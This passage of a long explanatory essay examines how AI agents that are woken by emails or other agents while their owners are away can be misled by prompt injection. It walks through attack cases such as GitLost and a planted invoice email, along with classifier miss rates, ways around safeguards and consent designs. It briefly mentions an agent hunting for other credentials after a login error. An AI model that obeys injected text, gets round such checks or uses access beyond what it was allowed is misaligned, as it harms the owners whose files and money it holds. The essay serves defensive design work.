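A stricter list also blocks honest people. If the supplier's new sales manager writes from a different address, a gate that silently drops messages from unknown senders will discard her email, and neither she nor the owner will know. Dropping messages silently makes sense for Claude Code, where the user rarely wants to hear from an unknown sender. For a business mailbox, the gate could leave the email unread and add it to a list for the owner to check.

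### Agents that have to answer strangers

A customer-service agent can't use an allowlist of senders, because it must answer people who have never written before. Open-source projects have the same problem with bug reports. Limits per sender are also weak, since it is easy to create a new email address. So most of the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can read and do.

For public repositories, GitHub recommends two layers of agents. In GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, an agent called Repo Assist looks at new issues and can only label or comment on them. Other agents can change code but read only trusted content. An attacker who misleads Repo Assist can make it post a silly comment or choose the wrong label, but the framework will reject any other action.

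One weak point in this design is the level of the content filter. The guide describes Repo Assist as reading all incoming content, but it sets the minimum to "unapproved", which by GitHub's definitions hides items submitted by people with no connection to the project. These could include a user's first bug report. To let the agent read everyone's reports, the developer has to set the minimum to "none", which removes the filter from the agent that is most exposed.

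The labels are the other weak point. A label can raise an issue to "approved" for the agents that change code, and GitHub Next gives "triaged" as an example. If the first agent can apply that label, a stranger who misleads it can get his text past the second agent's filter. The developer should therefore let only people apply approval labels.

Limiting what an agent can write isn't enough if it can read too much. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security published in July 2026, in which a stranger's GitHub issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. An agent with that access can leak private code in a comment, whereas commenting would be harmless if it could read only public text.

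The same reasoning applies to the customer-service agent that Zenity attacked, which could look up any customer. In a safer version, the software rather than the model would fill in whose records to fetch, using the sender's verified email address. A stranger could still wake the agent and persuade it to search, but he would get only records filed under his own address. However, some honest customers, such as a man asking about his wife's order or anyone who had changed email addresses since buying, would have to wait for a person to help them.

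## What happens when a woken agent needs permission and nobody is there?

Suppose the supplier's email also asks for the workshop's order forecast, so that the supplier can set aside enough oak. The standing instruction covers prices and confirmations but not forecasts, and the owner has set the software to ask her before the agent sends anyone a file. At 2:08 a.m. the agent proposes to send the forecast, and the software asks for her permission. The request could plausibly come from the supplier or from a thief. The owner could phone the supplier to check, but she is asleep.

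The software can respond in six ways, and a designer can combine them.

| Response | What happens at 2:08 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The run stops until the owner answers | The rest of the job stops too |
| Refuse | The agent can't send the forecast but can enter the prices | An honest supplier gets no answer, and the owner may not notice |
| Forward the question | The owner's phone shows the request | She has to wake up and decide from a short preview |
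| Approve in advance | The agent sends the file if she allowed this when she set it up | She decided before the email existed |
| Leave a draft | The agent writes the reply but doesn't send it | The supplier waits, and she has another item to review |
| Let a program decide | A separate check allows or blocks the email | The check sometimes makes mistakes |

### Waiting or refusing

According to Anthropic's documentation on 3 November 2026, a Claude Code session with a channel pauses by default if Claude reaches a permission prompt while the user is away from the terminal, and resumes only when the user responds. New messages join a queue, so one unanswered prompt probably delays all later messages. An attacker who can't extract a file could still stop the agent overnight by sending an email that triggers a permission prompt.

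A permission request can have a time limit, after which the system treats silence as a refusal. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, as of 24 November 2026 Claude Code used such a limit for commands that would delete an important directory, such as the user's home folder, in two modes where it otherwise seldom asked for permission. The terminal showed a two-minute countdown, and if nobody pressed a key, Claude Code denied the command and the agent carried on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denied further commands of this kind immediately until the user sent a new message.

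Scripts can also start Claude Code on a task with no terminal where someone could answer a permission request. In November, these runs by default denied any tool call that needed approval, unless a rule or another program approved it. A mode called "dontAsk" does the same in any session. The agent can still read files in its working folder, run read-only commands and use tools the owner has approved in advance. Claude Code also denies the tool Claude uses to ask its user questions, since nobody would answer.

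If the software refuses an action, the agent can still finish the rest of the job, but the owner may find the work half done in the morning without knowing why. A list of refused actions would help her. The agent may also try to get around the refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. An agent that can't attach the forecast might paste the figures into its confirmation of receipt, so the software has to block the information as well as the attachment.

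### Forwarding the question to a phone

Claude Code can relay a permission prompt through a chat channel. On 1 November 2026, according to Anthropic, the relay worked as follows:

1. Claude Code opens the prompt in the terminal and sends a copy to the channel's program, with a random five-letter ID.
2. The program forwards the request and its ID to the user's chat app.
3. The user replies "yes" or "no" with the ID.
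4. Claude Code applies the answer to that one call, if the request is still open. It ignores the reply if somebody at the terminal has answered first.

The ID prevents an answer to one question from approving another. With 25 possible letters in each position, there are nearly ten million IDs, so an attacker is unlikely to guess one. But if he can read the chat where the prompt appears, he can see the ID. Anyone who can reply through the channel can approve, so if the owner has added her supplier to it, the attacker may be able to request the forecast and then approve the request himself.

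The owner also has to judge the action from what fits on her phone. Claude Code removes invisible characters from the preview and masks passwords and keys that it recognises. It shows fields of up to 3,500 characters in full. In longer ones, it leaves out the middle and marks how many characters are missing, so the forecast could be in the part of a long email that she can't see. The preview also shows only the agent's proposed action. To decide whether the supplier really asked, she would need to see the incoming email and perhaps check with him.

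### Deciding everything in advance

A routine is a saved task that Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers. It starts on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens on GitHub. As of 2 June 2026, a routine never stopped for approval, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*. When creating a routine, the owner decided what it could do by choosing its repositories, network access and connectors (links to services such as Slack).

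The defaults restricted code changes and network access more than connectors. The agent could push code only to branches whose names began with "claude/", which kept its changes apart from the main code, and it could reach only a list of common development sites. But a new routine included all of the owner's connectors unless she removed some, and the agent could use every tool in them, including those that write. Connector traffic passed through Anthropic's servers and didn't need an entry on the list of permitted sites. If the workshop's owner had connected a service that sends email, a strict network setting would not stop the agent from sending the forecast through it.

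Outsiders can influence some routines. A new pull request (a proposed code change) can start one, and a program that calls a routine can add free text, such as an error report containing a stranger's words. Whatever the agent then does through the connected accounts appears under the owner's name. The owner may not notice a problem from the list of past runs, because a green status means only that the session started and ended without a technical fault.

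Advance approval is safest when it is narrow, but many people make it broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program in Python or another scripting language, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A rule that the owner wrote to avoid prompts at her desk also applies while she is away if a script starts Claude Code with the same settings and doesn't choose a permission mode.

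### Leaving a draft

An agent can often do everything except the last step. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool reports an error, and a routine finds the likely cause and opens a draft pull request with a fix. An engineer then reviews the draft instead of starting from scratch. The workshop's agent could likewise draft the reply without sending it and list the new prices as proposals.

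The owner might review such drafts more carefully than a series of permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People also reject plans because they would do the job differently, so the gap doesn't measure attention to security. But a whole reply with its recipient and attachment gives the owner more to judge than a single tool call, and she can read it when she chooses.

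A draft protects her only if creating it is harmless. On a public repository, anyone can read a draft pull request, so an agent that puts a secret in one has already leaked it. Some work also can't wait for her to approve a draft. If the supplier holds the oak only until 6 a.m. and the reply is still unsent, she would lose it just as she would with a refusal.

### Agent Rooms, contained and not contained

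Agent Rooms shows how hard designers find this choice. Its listener, a small program on the owner's machine, starts an agent when somebody mentions it in a shared room. Two pages of the product's documentation, stored two days apart in June 2026, gave opposite descriptions of what the agent could do once started.

The 21 June copy of Agent Rooms' *Real-time wake & spawn* described limits on what a woken agent could do. Claude Code ran in "dontAsk" mode and could use only the room's own tools and tools for reading and searching files. OpenAI's Codex ran in a sandbox and could write only in its workspace. Runs triggered by another owner's agent had extra restrictions.

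By 23 June, Agent Rooms' *Security & the Invoke risk* warned that a woken coding agent had no sandbox and could read and write any of the user's files, run any command and connect to the network. Agent Rooms said it chose this because a run without a terminal can't stop to ask for permission. It argued that a sandboxed agent either hangs at the prompt or cancels its own tool calls, so it can read and reply but never finish real work.

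The second account is safer to plan for because it is later and much more explicit. A 21 June copy of Agent Rooms' *Scopes* also described the relevant permission without mentioning unsandboxed execution, which suggests that the design or its description changed around then. But the dates show only when the copies were made, so both accounts may have been online at the same time, and neither establishes how the product works now. An owner can check by looking at the command the listener uses to start her agent.

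An agent can do real work inside a sandbox. Permission prompts control whether an agent must ask before it acts, while a sandbox limits what its actions can reach. Anthropic treats the two as separate settings, so a developer can put a copy of a project in a container, turn off the prompts, and let the agent edit and test the code there. Claude Code's routines work on cloned repositories without any permission prompts and can still propose finished changes. An agent with read-only access can also do useful work in GitHub's framework, which passes the agent's requests to a separate job.

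Agent Rooms is right on the narrower point that an agent that can only read files can't build software, and that an agent will get stuck if it runs into prompts nobody answers. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because the owner has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, an agent can't repair its owner's computer from inside an isolated sandbox.

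Agent Rooms offered some protection in the unsandboxed design. The listener limited how many agents could start, and the owner could stop a run or make Claude read-only. The listener also removed cloud credentials from the settings a new agent inherits. According to Agent Rooms, this means a tricked agent "has nothing of yours to exfiltrate". This claim can't be correct if the agent can read any file the user can, since those files may include contracts, private keys and saved passwords.

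### Letting a program decide

A program that checks each action can work at any hour, and it can permit more actions than a fixed list of approved tools would. Microsoft Defender, a security product, can run these checks for agents built in Copilot Studio. Before the agent uses a tool or searches its documents, Copilot Studio sends Defender the details of the proposed step, the results of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the step.

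Microsoft's main example resembles the workshop. Every email to an invoice address wakes a finance agent, which records payment details and confirms receipt. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's documents for sensitive information and email it to him. Defender blocks the search before it runs, records the block in the agent's activity history and alerts the security team. Microsoft doesn't report how often Defender misses attacks or blocks harmless actions.

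Anthropic has published such rates for auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. A first check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to suspicious text. The classifier then judges the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code approves simple reading and edits inside the project without classifier review. Rules that approve almost any command in advance don't apply in auto mode, so the classifier reviews those commands too. The classifier's fast first pass tends to block, and a slower pass with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

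In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it had read. An email could therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier. Defender does receive context from the triggering email, which gives it more evidence, but if it uses a language model to judge, the attacker's text might mislead that model too.

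The table gives the results that Anthropic first published and those that Anthropic added in August 2026, when the classifier had changed.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, each also shown to a paid tester (August) | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86% |
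| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company (August) | Missed 12% before changes and 7% afterwards |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

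The classifier did better than the testers, but the testers worked in a test environment where no mistake could hurt them. An owner might look more closely at a request to send out her own files. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on frequent prompts. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts, which is consistent with the approval fatigue Anthropic had warned of. At night, the alternatives to the classifier are refusing the action or not checking it, and a classifier that misses one dangerous action in ten is much better than no check.

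Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without extra safeguards, which would be about two of 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, not the classifier.

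An unattended run may give a misled agent more chances to get past the classifier. Auto mode originally ended a run with no terminal after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. By 24 November, according to Anthropic, Claude Code still blocked individual actions but let the run continue. If the classifier independently missed 5.7% of attempts, an agent that kept trying would have a 16% chance of getting one through in three attempts and a 69% chance in twenty. The real increase is probably smaller, because the classifier would often judge similar attempts the same way. An owner who wants an automatic stop now has to add her own.

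If the owner writes in the session that the agent must not send any files, the classifier will block emails with files attached, but Claude Code may lose that instruction when it summarises a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen. The classifier could also mistake the attacker's words for the owner's consent if the email arrived under the "user" label, as could the defences that compare an action with the user's request.

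### Checking where an action came from

Maloyan and Namiot avoid asking a model to judge the action. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, they propose a gate that lets an action proceed only if every source behind it is trusted, or if the owner has approved that exact action once. They write the rule as

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ (Π(α) ⊆ T ∨ attest(α))

Here α is the proposed action, and C is a fixed list of action types that the gate can handle, such as sending a message, changing a file or creating a scheduled job. The condition wf(α) requires that the software can identify the origin of everything that contributed to the action. Π(α) is the set of those origins, each recorded as a channel, a person and a device. T is the set of origins that the owner trusts, and attest(α) is true if the owner has given a valid approval for this action.

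The gate treats everything that has entered the context window since the session began as having influenced the model, and a summary keeps the origin labels of whatever it summarises. Rewording an email therefore can't remove its label. This would stop the scheduled-job attack, because the saved note would still carry the label of the attacker's email when the owner asked for the job.

Each approval is tied to a digital fingerprint, which the software computes from the action's type, sources, contents and destination, and from the owner's device. If the agent changes one character of the destination address, the fingerprint no longer matches the approved one. The approval also expires and works only once, so the agent can't reuse it to send the same file every night.

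The gate blocks the order forecast and the theft of the confidential files, because the supplier isn't in T and the owner has approved nothing. But it also blocks the new prices and the confirmation of receipt, since the supplier's email contributed to those too. If the owner adds the supplier to T, the prices go through, but so does the theft, because the attacker writes from the supplier's real account. The rule can't allow a supplier to trigger a price change without also allowing the supplier to trigger the sending of a file. To get useful work done overnight, the owner would have to combine the gate with drafts, which the agent prepares and she approves in the morning after seeing the exact changes, or leave the price entry to a separate program with very limited powers.

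The gate can also interrupt her own work. If the email is added to a session she later uses, her next request to send an unrelated message will need approval too, because the email is still among the sources. Starting a fresh session for each incoming message would avoid this.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate never lets an action through in breach of the rule, provided that seven assumptions hold:

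- Everything the agent reads or writes passes through the gate's checkpoints.
- The software sets each source label from a verified identity, and the model can't edit it.
- The software can list everything that contributed to an action, and blocks the action if it can't.
- Approvals arrive only through a separate channel, secured by hardware, to which the model can't write.
- Each approval carries a signature that nobody can forge.
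- The software keeps a permanent record of used approvals, and no two share a number.
- Two different actions never produce the same fingerprint in practice, and the same action always produces the same one.

The first assumption is hard to meet because a plugin that contacts the network directly would bypass the gate. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the whole agent. The fourth and fifth assumptions rule out a plain "yes" in a chat app, so Claude Code's relay would not meet them. Even if all seven assumptions hold, the gate can't protect an owner who approves a payment to the false bank account.

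The published code covers the decision rule and five of the ten checkpoints, connected to a simplified version of OpenClaw's process for creating scheduled jobs. In its tests, the gate blocked the attacker's job and allowed one that came only from the owner. Of the 42 tests, 13 only check that the relevant lines of OpenClaw's source code are at the locations the paper cites. When the paper appeared in May 2026, nobody had deployed the gate or tested it against attackers who adapt to it. Nor had anyone measured how much it hinders ordinary use, which Maloyan and Namiot planned to study on 50 harmless tasks. It could hinder an inbox agent a lot, since nearly every useful action would need the owner's approval.

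## Why do some designers require a separate approval for unattended action between agents?

Suppose the timber supplier starts using an agent too, and the two businesses put their agents in a shared chat room to arrange deliveries. At 2:07 a.m. the supplier's agent posts a request for the workshop's order forecast. By joining the room, the workshop's owner agreed to let her agent receive and read such messages. Some designers treat that as all she agreed to, so their systems require a separate unattended-action permission before a message from somebody else's agent can start hers and have it act while she is asleep.

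Without that permission, the request stays in the room until she asks her agent in the morning what has come in. She can then decide about the forecast herself, but six hours later. The permission controls only how a run starts, so it won't protect her from false information that her agent later reads at her request, such as a new bank account number for the supplier.

### A peer's message is not the owner's instruction

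The workshop's agent may open the owner's files because she gave it that authority, but the supplier's agent has no such authority and doesn't gain it by proving its identity. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, advises companies to have agents sign their messages so that the recipient can check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A valid signature shows that the request for the forecast came from the supplier's agent, but not that the workshop's owner wants to share the forecast. It doesn't even show that anybody at the supplier wants the forecast, since a stranger's email may have misled the supplier's agent into asking.

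The IETF's *agent-trust-auth-framework* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard, applies the same caution between organisations. Under its definition of a domain boundary, one side must explicitly establish trust before assuming that the other side's credentials and policies are valid.

If a message can start the agent, labelling it as outside content may not be enough protection, because Ye and colleagues found that models often go by a text's style and not its label. Keeping the agent from starting avoids this risk. A designer could instead follow David C's rule for the UK National Cyber Security Centre and let the agent start with only the supplier's privileges. It could then confirm a delivery date that both sides already know, but it couldn't open the forecast. For routine questions, this would protect the owner about as well as a separate approval, without the wait.

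### How consent to one agent can reach others

An agent that can't do something may be able to ask one that can. *Agent-to-Agent Communications* is one operator's account of running ten OpenClaw agents. Some talked with family members and had few tools, while a main agent handled the owner's messages and could reach private email. In an early version, a restricted agent messaged the main agent, which fetched private email for it. The contents ended up in the restricted agent's session.

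The operator turned off messages between agents and later restored them with several controls. Restricted agents can write to certain named agents, but they can't list other agents' sessions, read their transcripts or start new agents. OpenClaw attaches a record of the sending agent to each message, and the main agent has instructions to treat these messages as requests from family members, not the owner. If an agent tries to run a command that isn't on its list of allowed commands, the software sends the owner an approval request on Telegram and blocks the command if the owner doesn't answer.

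The operator ran six tests on 2 March 2026, and the system passed them all. Three tried to get at the owner's email through the main agent. Each time, the restricted agent refused before sending anything, so the tests never showed whether the main agent would refuse, as it had failed to do in the original incident. Two later tests sent hostile emails to a separate email agent, which ignored the instructions in both.

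*Agent-to-Agent Communications* calls the remaining risk low, partly because a family member could always text the owner and ask for the same information. That comparison holds only if the main agent refuses as reliably as its owner would, because a message at night reaches an agent that can open the mailbox without the owner there to say no.

Between businesses the chain can be longer. The workshop's owner approves the supplier's agent, which may take requests from a haulier's agent, which may take requests from the agents of the haulier's customers. If every owner approves five other agents and none of them overlap, 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents are within three steps of an owner's agent, and she has approved only five of them. A separate permission doesn't stop the others' requests from reaching her agent if the software checks only the last sender, because a request from the haulier's agent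 then appears to come from the supplier's.

The software would have to keep a record of the whole chain and narrow the agent's authority at every step. The rule A = J ∩ S, which keeps only what the job needs and the sender could properly request, then applies to each of the n agents in the chain:

A = J ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

The supplier might properly ask for the forecast, but the haulier might not, so a request that began with the haulier shouldn't produce it.

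Trinity, the platform where agents share rooms, limits the chain more simply. An agent can wake others already in a room by mentioning them, but only a person can add a new agent, according to *Shared Sessions (Rooms)*, as updated on 17 November 2026. This means a person chose every agent in the room, but it doesn't restrict what the agents ask of one another.

### Loops and responsibility

The danger of endless loops is a fairly weak argument for a separate permission, because the permission doesn't stop a loop once both owners have granted it. A cap on hand-offs would end the loop. *Shared Sessions (Rooms)* also describes a limit of 30 wake-ups per participant in five minutes, after which further mentions join the transcript without waking anyone. Still, if the owner pays for every run that other people's agents start, it seems reasonable to ask her first.

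A better argument is that people can be held responsible for replies they never approved. David Proctor, who develops the Open Gateway Protocol (OGP) for connecting agents that belong to different people, gives an example in Trilogy AI's *[Opinion] Federation Without Governance Is a Loaded Gun*. A colleague's agent asked his agent a question, and his agent drafted and sent an answer without showing him. He learned of the exchange only when the colleague mentioned it. If the answer had committed him to a meeting, the colleague would reasonably have held him to it, even though nobody had asked him whether his agent could speak for him.

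Agent Rooms requires identity verification before people's agents can work together, so that a real person is accountable for each one. The workshop's owner then knows whom to complain to about a bad request, but not what the other person had agreed to. A dated record of that person's own consent is better evidence of what they authorised. Such a record can also protect the company that sells the software. Agent Rooms tells its users that turning on unattended runs is their decision and their risk, so an owner who turns them on without understanding the setting takes on responsibility without gaining any control.

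### Scopes and grants in Agent Rooms

Agent Rooms, a small product, builds the separation into its permissions. Its own documentation is the only source for how it works. The copies described earlier date from June 2026, and the product may have changed since. An owner gives each agent some or all of five permissions, called scopes, which the *Scopes reference* numbers.

| Scope | Value | What it allows |
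|---|---|---|
| READ | 1 | Reading messages, files and the task board |
| WRITE | 2 | Sending messages, managing tasks, and consent operations |
| UPLOAD | 4 | Sharing and deleting files |
| DOWNLOAD | 8 | Fetching files |
| INVOKE | 16 | Acting in rooms that contain other owners' agents |

The software stores an agent's scopes as the sum of their values. The first four add up to 15, and all five add up to 31. If a program creates an agent without naming any scopes, the backend function assigns 31, so the agent gets Invoke even though nobody chose it. Assigning 15 would be safer. In the app, the user picks a default when connecting an agent.

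The documentation defines Invoke in two ways. On the scope pages, which the table follows, Invoke concerns only rooms with more than one owner. According to the security page, it is the permission to be woken at all, and an agent without it will never start by itself. The difference matters even to an owner who works alone. Suppose one of her agents copies customers' emails into a private room and mentions another of her agents there. Leaving Invoke off stops the second agent from waking if the security page is right, but may not if the scope pages are right, since she owns all the agents.

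Between owners, Invoke isn't enough. A person must first accept the invitation to a room, according to Agent Rooms' *Accept an invite*, because agents never accept for themselves. (An agent can join a room by itself in Fastio, another product with shared rooms, once an administrator has given it a one-time link.) The other owner must also have an active grant, a consent that covers work between the two owners and that either the scope check or the security settings can't replace. Finally, each task needs the receiving owner's acceptance. For a task from another owner, the documented conditions amount to

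Run ⇔ (s AND 16) ≠ 0 ∧ g ∧ c = accepted

Here s is the agent's scope number, g is true while the grant is active, and c is the consent state of the task. AND keeps only the bits set in both numbers, so 15 AND 16 gives 0 and 31 AND 16 gives 16.

The supplier's request for the forecast would go through these steps:

1. The supplier's agent assigns the task to the workshop's agent in the shared room.
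2. The software checks for Invoke. If the scope is missing, it returns the error FORBIDDEN_SCOPE.
3. The software checks for an active grant between the two owners. If there is none, it returns NO_GRANT.
4. With both in place, the task goes to the owner's consent inbox as "pending", and her agent leaves it alone.
5. At 8 a.m. she accepts it, and her agent can claim the task. If she rejects it, the task goes back to the supplier's agent.

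Agent Rooms' *Approve, reject, or stop a task* explains the fourth step by saying that acting on a pending task "would conscript your agent". Waiting is the default, but the owner can change this for each room, and Agent Rooms' *Set your cross-owner consent mode* lists four modes.

| Mode | What happens to the supplier's request at 2:07 |
|---|---|
| Task by task (default) | It waits for the owner |
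| Approve all | The software accepts it, along with every other task in the room |
| Trust a collaborator | The software accepts it if she has named the supplier |
| Trust the room | The software accepts it, whoever in the room sent it |

By these descriptions, "approve all" and "trust the room" do almost the same thing. Agent Rooms compares the trust modes to opting out of permission prompts and warns that a trusted collaborator's content is still untrusted input. If an attacker has misled the supplier's agent, any of the last three modes could let the attacker's request through while the owner sleeps. The default mode holds the request until morning, but she may still accept it because it looks plausible and comes from a supplier she knows.

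Two details could weaken the default. First, Agent Rooms' *Consent & task lifecycle* applies the modes to task proposals, but an ordinary mention can also wake an agent. If a mention needs only Invoke and a grant, the supplier's agent could ask for the forecast in a mention and bypass the inbox. Second, the WRITE scope covers consent operations as well as ordinary messages. According to the documentation, agents respect the consent mode but don't set it. If the scope is the only control, an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction could accept the attacker's task itself. An owner should confirm that the software reserves consent operations for people.

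The owner can revoke a grant, which stops that collaborator from waking the agent again. She can also delete a compromised room, which halts every run in progress and removes all its agents. Neither step can recall a forecast the agent has already sent, and she can't take either one while she is asleep. A grant that expired each evening would protect her at night automatically.

### Other places to draw the line

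x1agent's *Permission grants* makes starting another agent a type of grant of its own, separate from permission to use a tool. The record shows whether somebody has used up or revoked the grant, so the owner can tell what she once approved from what an agent may still do. Sigroom's *Rooms And Capabilities*, which its developers last checked on 1 June 2026, puts the boundary between advice and changes. A person's guidance in a room doesn't by itself let an agent alter files. The agent also needs an active capability, a permission that names its holder, expires at a set time and covers only certain events.

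Trinity lets a colleague join a room to read and talk, but not to approve, spend or reassign work. The colleague can also wake agents, because talking includes mentioning them. *Shared Sessions (Rooms)* sends approvals to each agent's primary contact instead. This suits colleagues who are happy to let each other question their agents but not spend their budgets.

Thenvoi's *Contacts & Discovery* requires consent at an earlier step. Agents with different owners can connect only after both sides agree, and either side can revoke the contact at any time. But once an agent is in a chat room, mentioning it delivers the message and triggers its processing, according to Thenvoi's *Chat Room Channel*. The only access rule described there is that the agent must be a participant. Joining the supplier's room would therefore in effect allow the supplier's agent to start the workshop's agent.

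### Pausing for authorisation in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents built by different companies exchange tasks. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, includes a state called "authorisation required", in which an agent stops partway through a task because it lacks the authority for the next step. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes how this works. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps in the protocol, but the paper quotes the specification at length.

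The agent that requested the work has to obtain the authorisation. If it is working for another agent, it can pause its own task too, and so on back along the chain until the request reaches a person. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks one agent to find out why a shop's checkout is slow. That agent hands the job to a specialist agent, which finds that restarting a payment service would fix the problem. Both tasks pause, and the engineer sees the proposed restart next to the goal she set.

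The example has only one person at the end of the chain. In the workshop's case, the pause would go back to someone at the supplier, since the supplier's agent asked for the forecast. That person can't approve releasing the workshop's file. The workshop's software would have to ask its own owner, which A2A allows.

A2A also doesn't define what an authorisation covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to a working draft that AGNTCY quotes. Agents must not treat the pause itself as permission. They also must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for it. For example, if the owner approves sharing this month's forecast, the supplier's agent can't assume that it may have next month's.

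An A2A request also has no field that names the skill or action the sender wants, so the receiving agent must work this out from free text. A gate that runs outside the model before the agent starts can therefore verify that the message comes from the supplier, but not that it asks for a delivery date rather than a forecast. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which senders declare the action and the data they want. The declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, and the receiving agent would still compare it with the work it was about to perform. Nobody had registered such an extension when AGNTCY described it.

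A2A requires an access check on every operation but lets each developer set the rules, so developers can choose whether to require a separate permission for waking an agent. A2A tasks can also be paused, which is useful at night because a paused task could wait until the owner wakes up. AGNTCY's own approval prompt blocks a single call and waits only a short time for an answer.

### Precedents for treating absence separately

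Login systems faced a similar choice before AI agents did. When a person signs in to one service with an account from another, the first service receives an access token, a temporary key to some of the person's data. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens later. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for such logins, has an optional scope called offline_access. *OpenID Connect Basic Client Implementer's Guide 1.0* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) lists it alongside the scopes for a user's email and address.

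*add scope for offline access*, an entry in the OpenID working group's issue tracker, describes a design in which refresh tokens by default last only as long as the user's login session, and logging out revokes them. A service that needs access when the user is "not present" asks for offline_access and gets a refresh token that isn't tied to the session. Another entry, *offline_access prior consent and application_type*, quotes the standard's rule that the login server must ignore a request for offline_access unless the service has asked for a consent prompt or other conditions permit the access.

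Developers apply the standard unevenly. go-oidc-provider's *Refresh tokens* describes a software library that issues refresh tokens by default without offline_access, so the scope affects only the consent prompt and the token's lifetime. *offline_access*, a reference page on Microsoft's permissions, describes a stricter arrangement in which an application uses the scope to request a refresh token explicitly. The same variation could affect agents, since Model Context Protocol's *OIDC refresh token guidance* proposes rules for using the scope when agents connect to outside tools.

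The precedent supports asking separately about access in the user's absence, but it covers only part of the problem with agents. A calendar service with offline_access can read the workshop owner's appointments at night, but it follows its own program, whereas an agent may choose its next action based on a stranger's message. The owner therefore needs to decide who may start the agent, as well as whether its access continues while she is away.

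A closer parallel is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets rules for purchases by AI agents and has separate "human present" and "human not present" modes. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final basket and approves it. A user who will be absent instead signs a mandate, which limits what her agent may buy. She signs it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. *Life of a Transaction*, from an earlier version of AP2, gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100.

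The mandate also names the agent's public key, so another program can't use it. When the agent finds a suitable purchase c, it signs the details with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check them against the relevant limits. In simplified form, a purchase at time t is valid if

valid(c) ⇔ signed(c) ∧ t < t_exp ∧ k(c) for every k ∈ K

where K is the set of limits that the user signed and t_exp is when the mandate expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the job.

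The workshop's owner could sign a mandate to buy oak from her supplier for at most $2,000 before Friday. If the usual price is $1,500, a misled agent could still overpay by $500, but it couldn't buy anything else or spend more. If she copied the supplier's bank account number from a source she trusted, a limit naming that account would also stop a payment to the false one. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit. But the mandate doesn't limit whose message can prompt the purchase, so anyone who could persuade the agent could spend all the money she had allowed.

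Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to reuse a mandate for another purchase unless the first attempt has failed. A misled agent might ignore that rule, so another party should also count how often the mandate is used. The specification leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later, so it doesn't yet define how a mandate should narrow as it passes from agent to agent.

### Is absence the right thing to check?

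One objection is that the danger depends on the action, not on whether anyone is present. An agent can safely tell the supplier that the workshop opens at nine when nobody is there, but sending money to a thief is harmful at any hour. The design of the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), described in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), follows this reasoning. ANP connects agents across the internet and gives each user two kinds of key. An agent can use the ordinary key by itself for low-risk operations such as looking up public information. Transferring funds, submitting important data or disclosing private information requires a key called humanAuthorization, which the agent can sign with only after its user has confirmed the request, for example with a fingerprint or password.

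Under ANP's rule, the workshop's agent could tell the supplier the opening hours at night, but it would need the owner's approval before sharing the forecast, just as it would if she were at her desk. She wouldn't need to give a separate permission for nights. Sorting actions by risk is hard because a forecast may be harmless to share with one supplier but valuable to a competitor, and several harmless answers can together reveal something private. Chang and colleagues give examples of high-risk operations but no method for sorting the rest, and the white paper reports no tests.

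Solace's *Enabling Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* likewise describes a single permission that applies whether or not a person is present. It lets an identity start a particular agent by direct request, through another agent or on a schedule. An administrator can still refuse the permission to another company's agent. But a person who may use an agent at her desk could also schedule it to run overnight without further consent.

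An owner's presence matters more for some actions than for others. She can't get back a file that her agent has emailed, but if the agent is copying customer records one at a time, she might stop it after the third. This supports a limit on unattended runs, though not necessarily a separate permission for them. If an owner could have only one protection, a strict limit on the agent's actions would be better, because it works whether or not she is watching. A separate permission to wake the agent adds the most protection when the agent has wide access that its owner can't easily reduce.

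### When one consent covers everything

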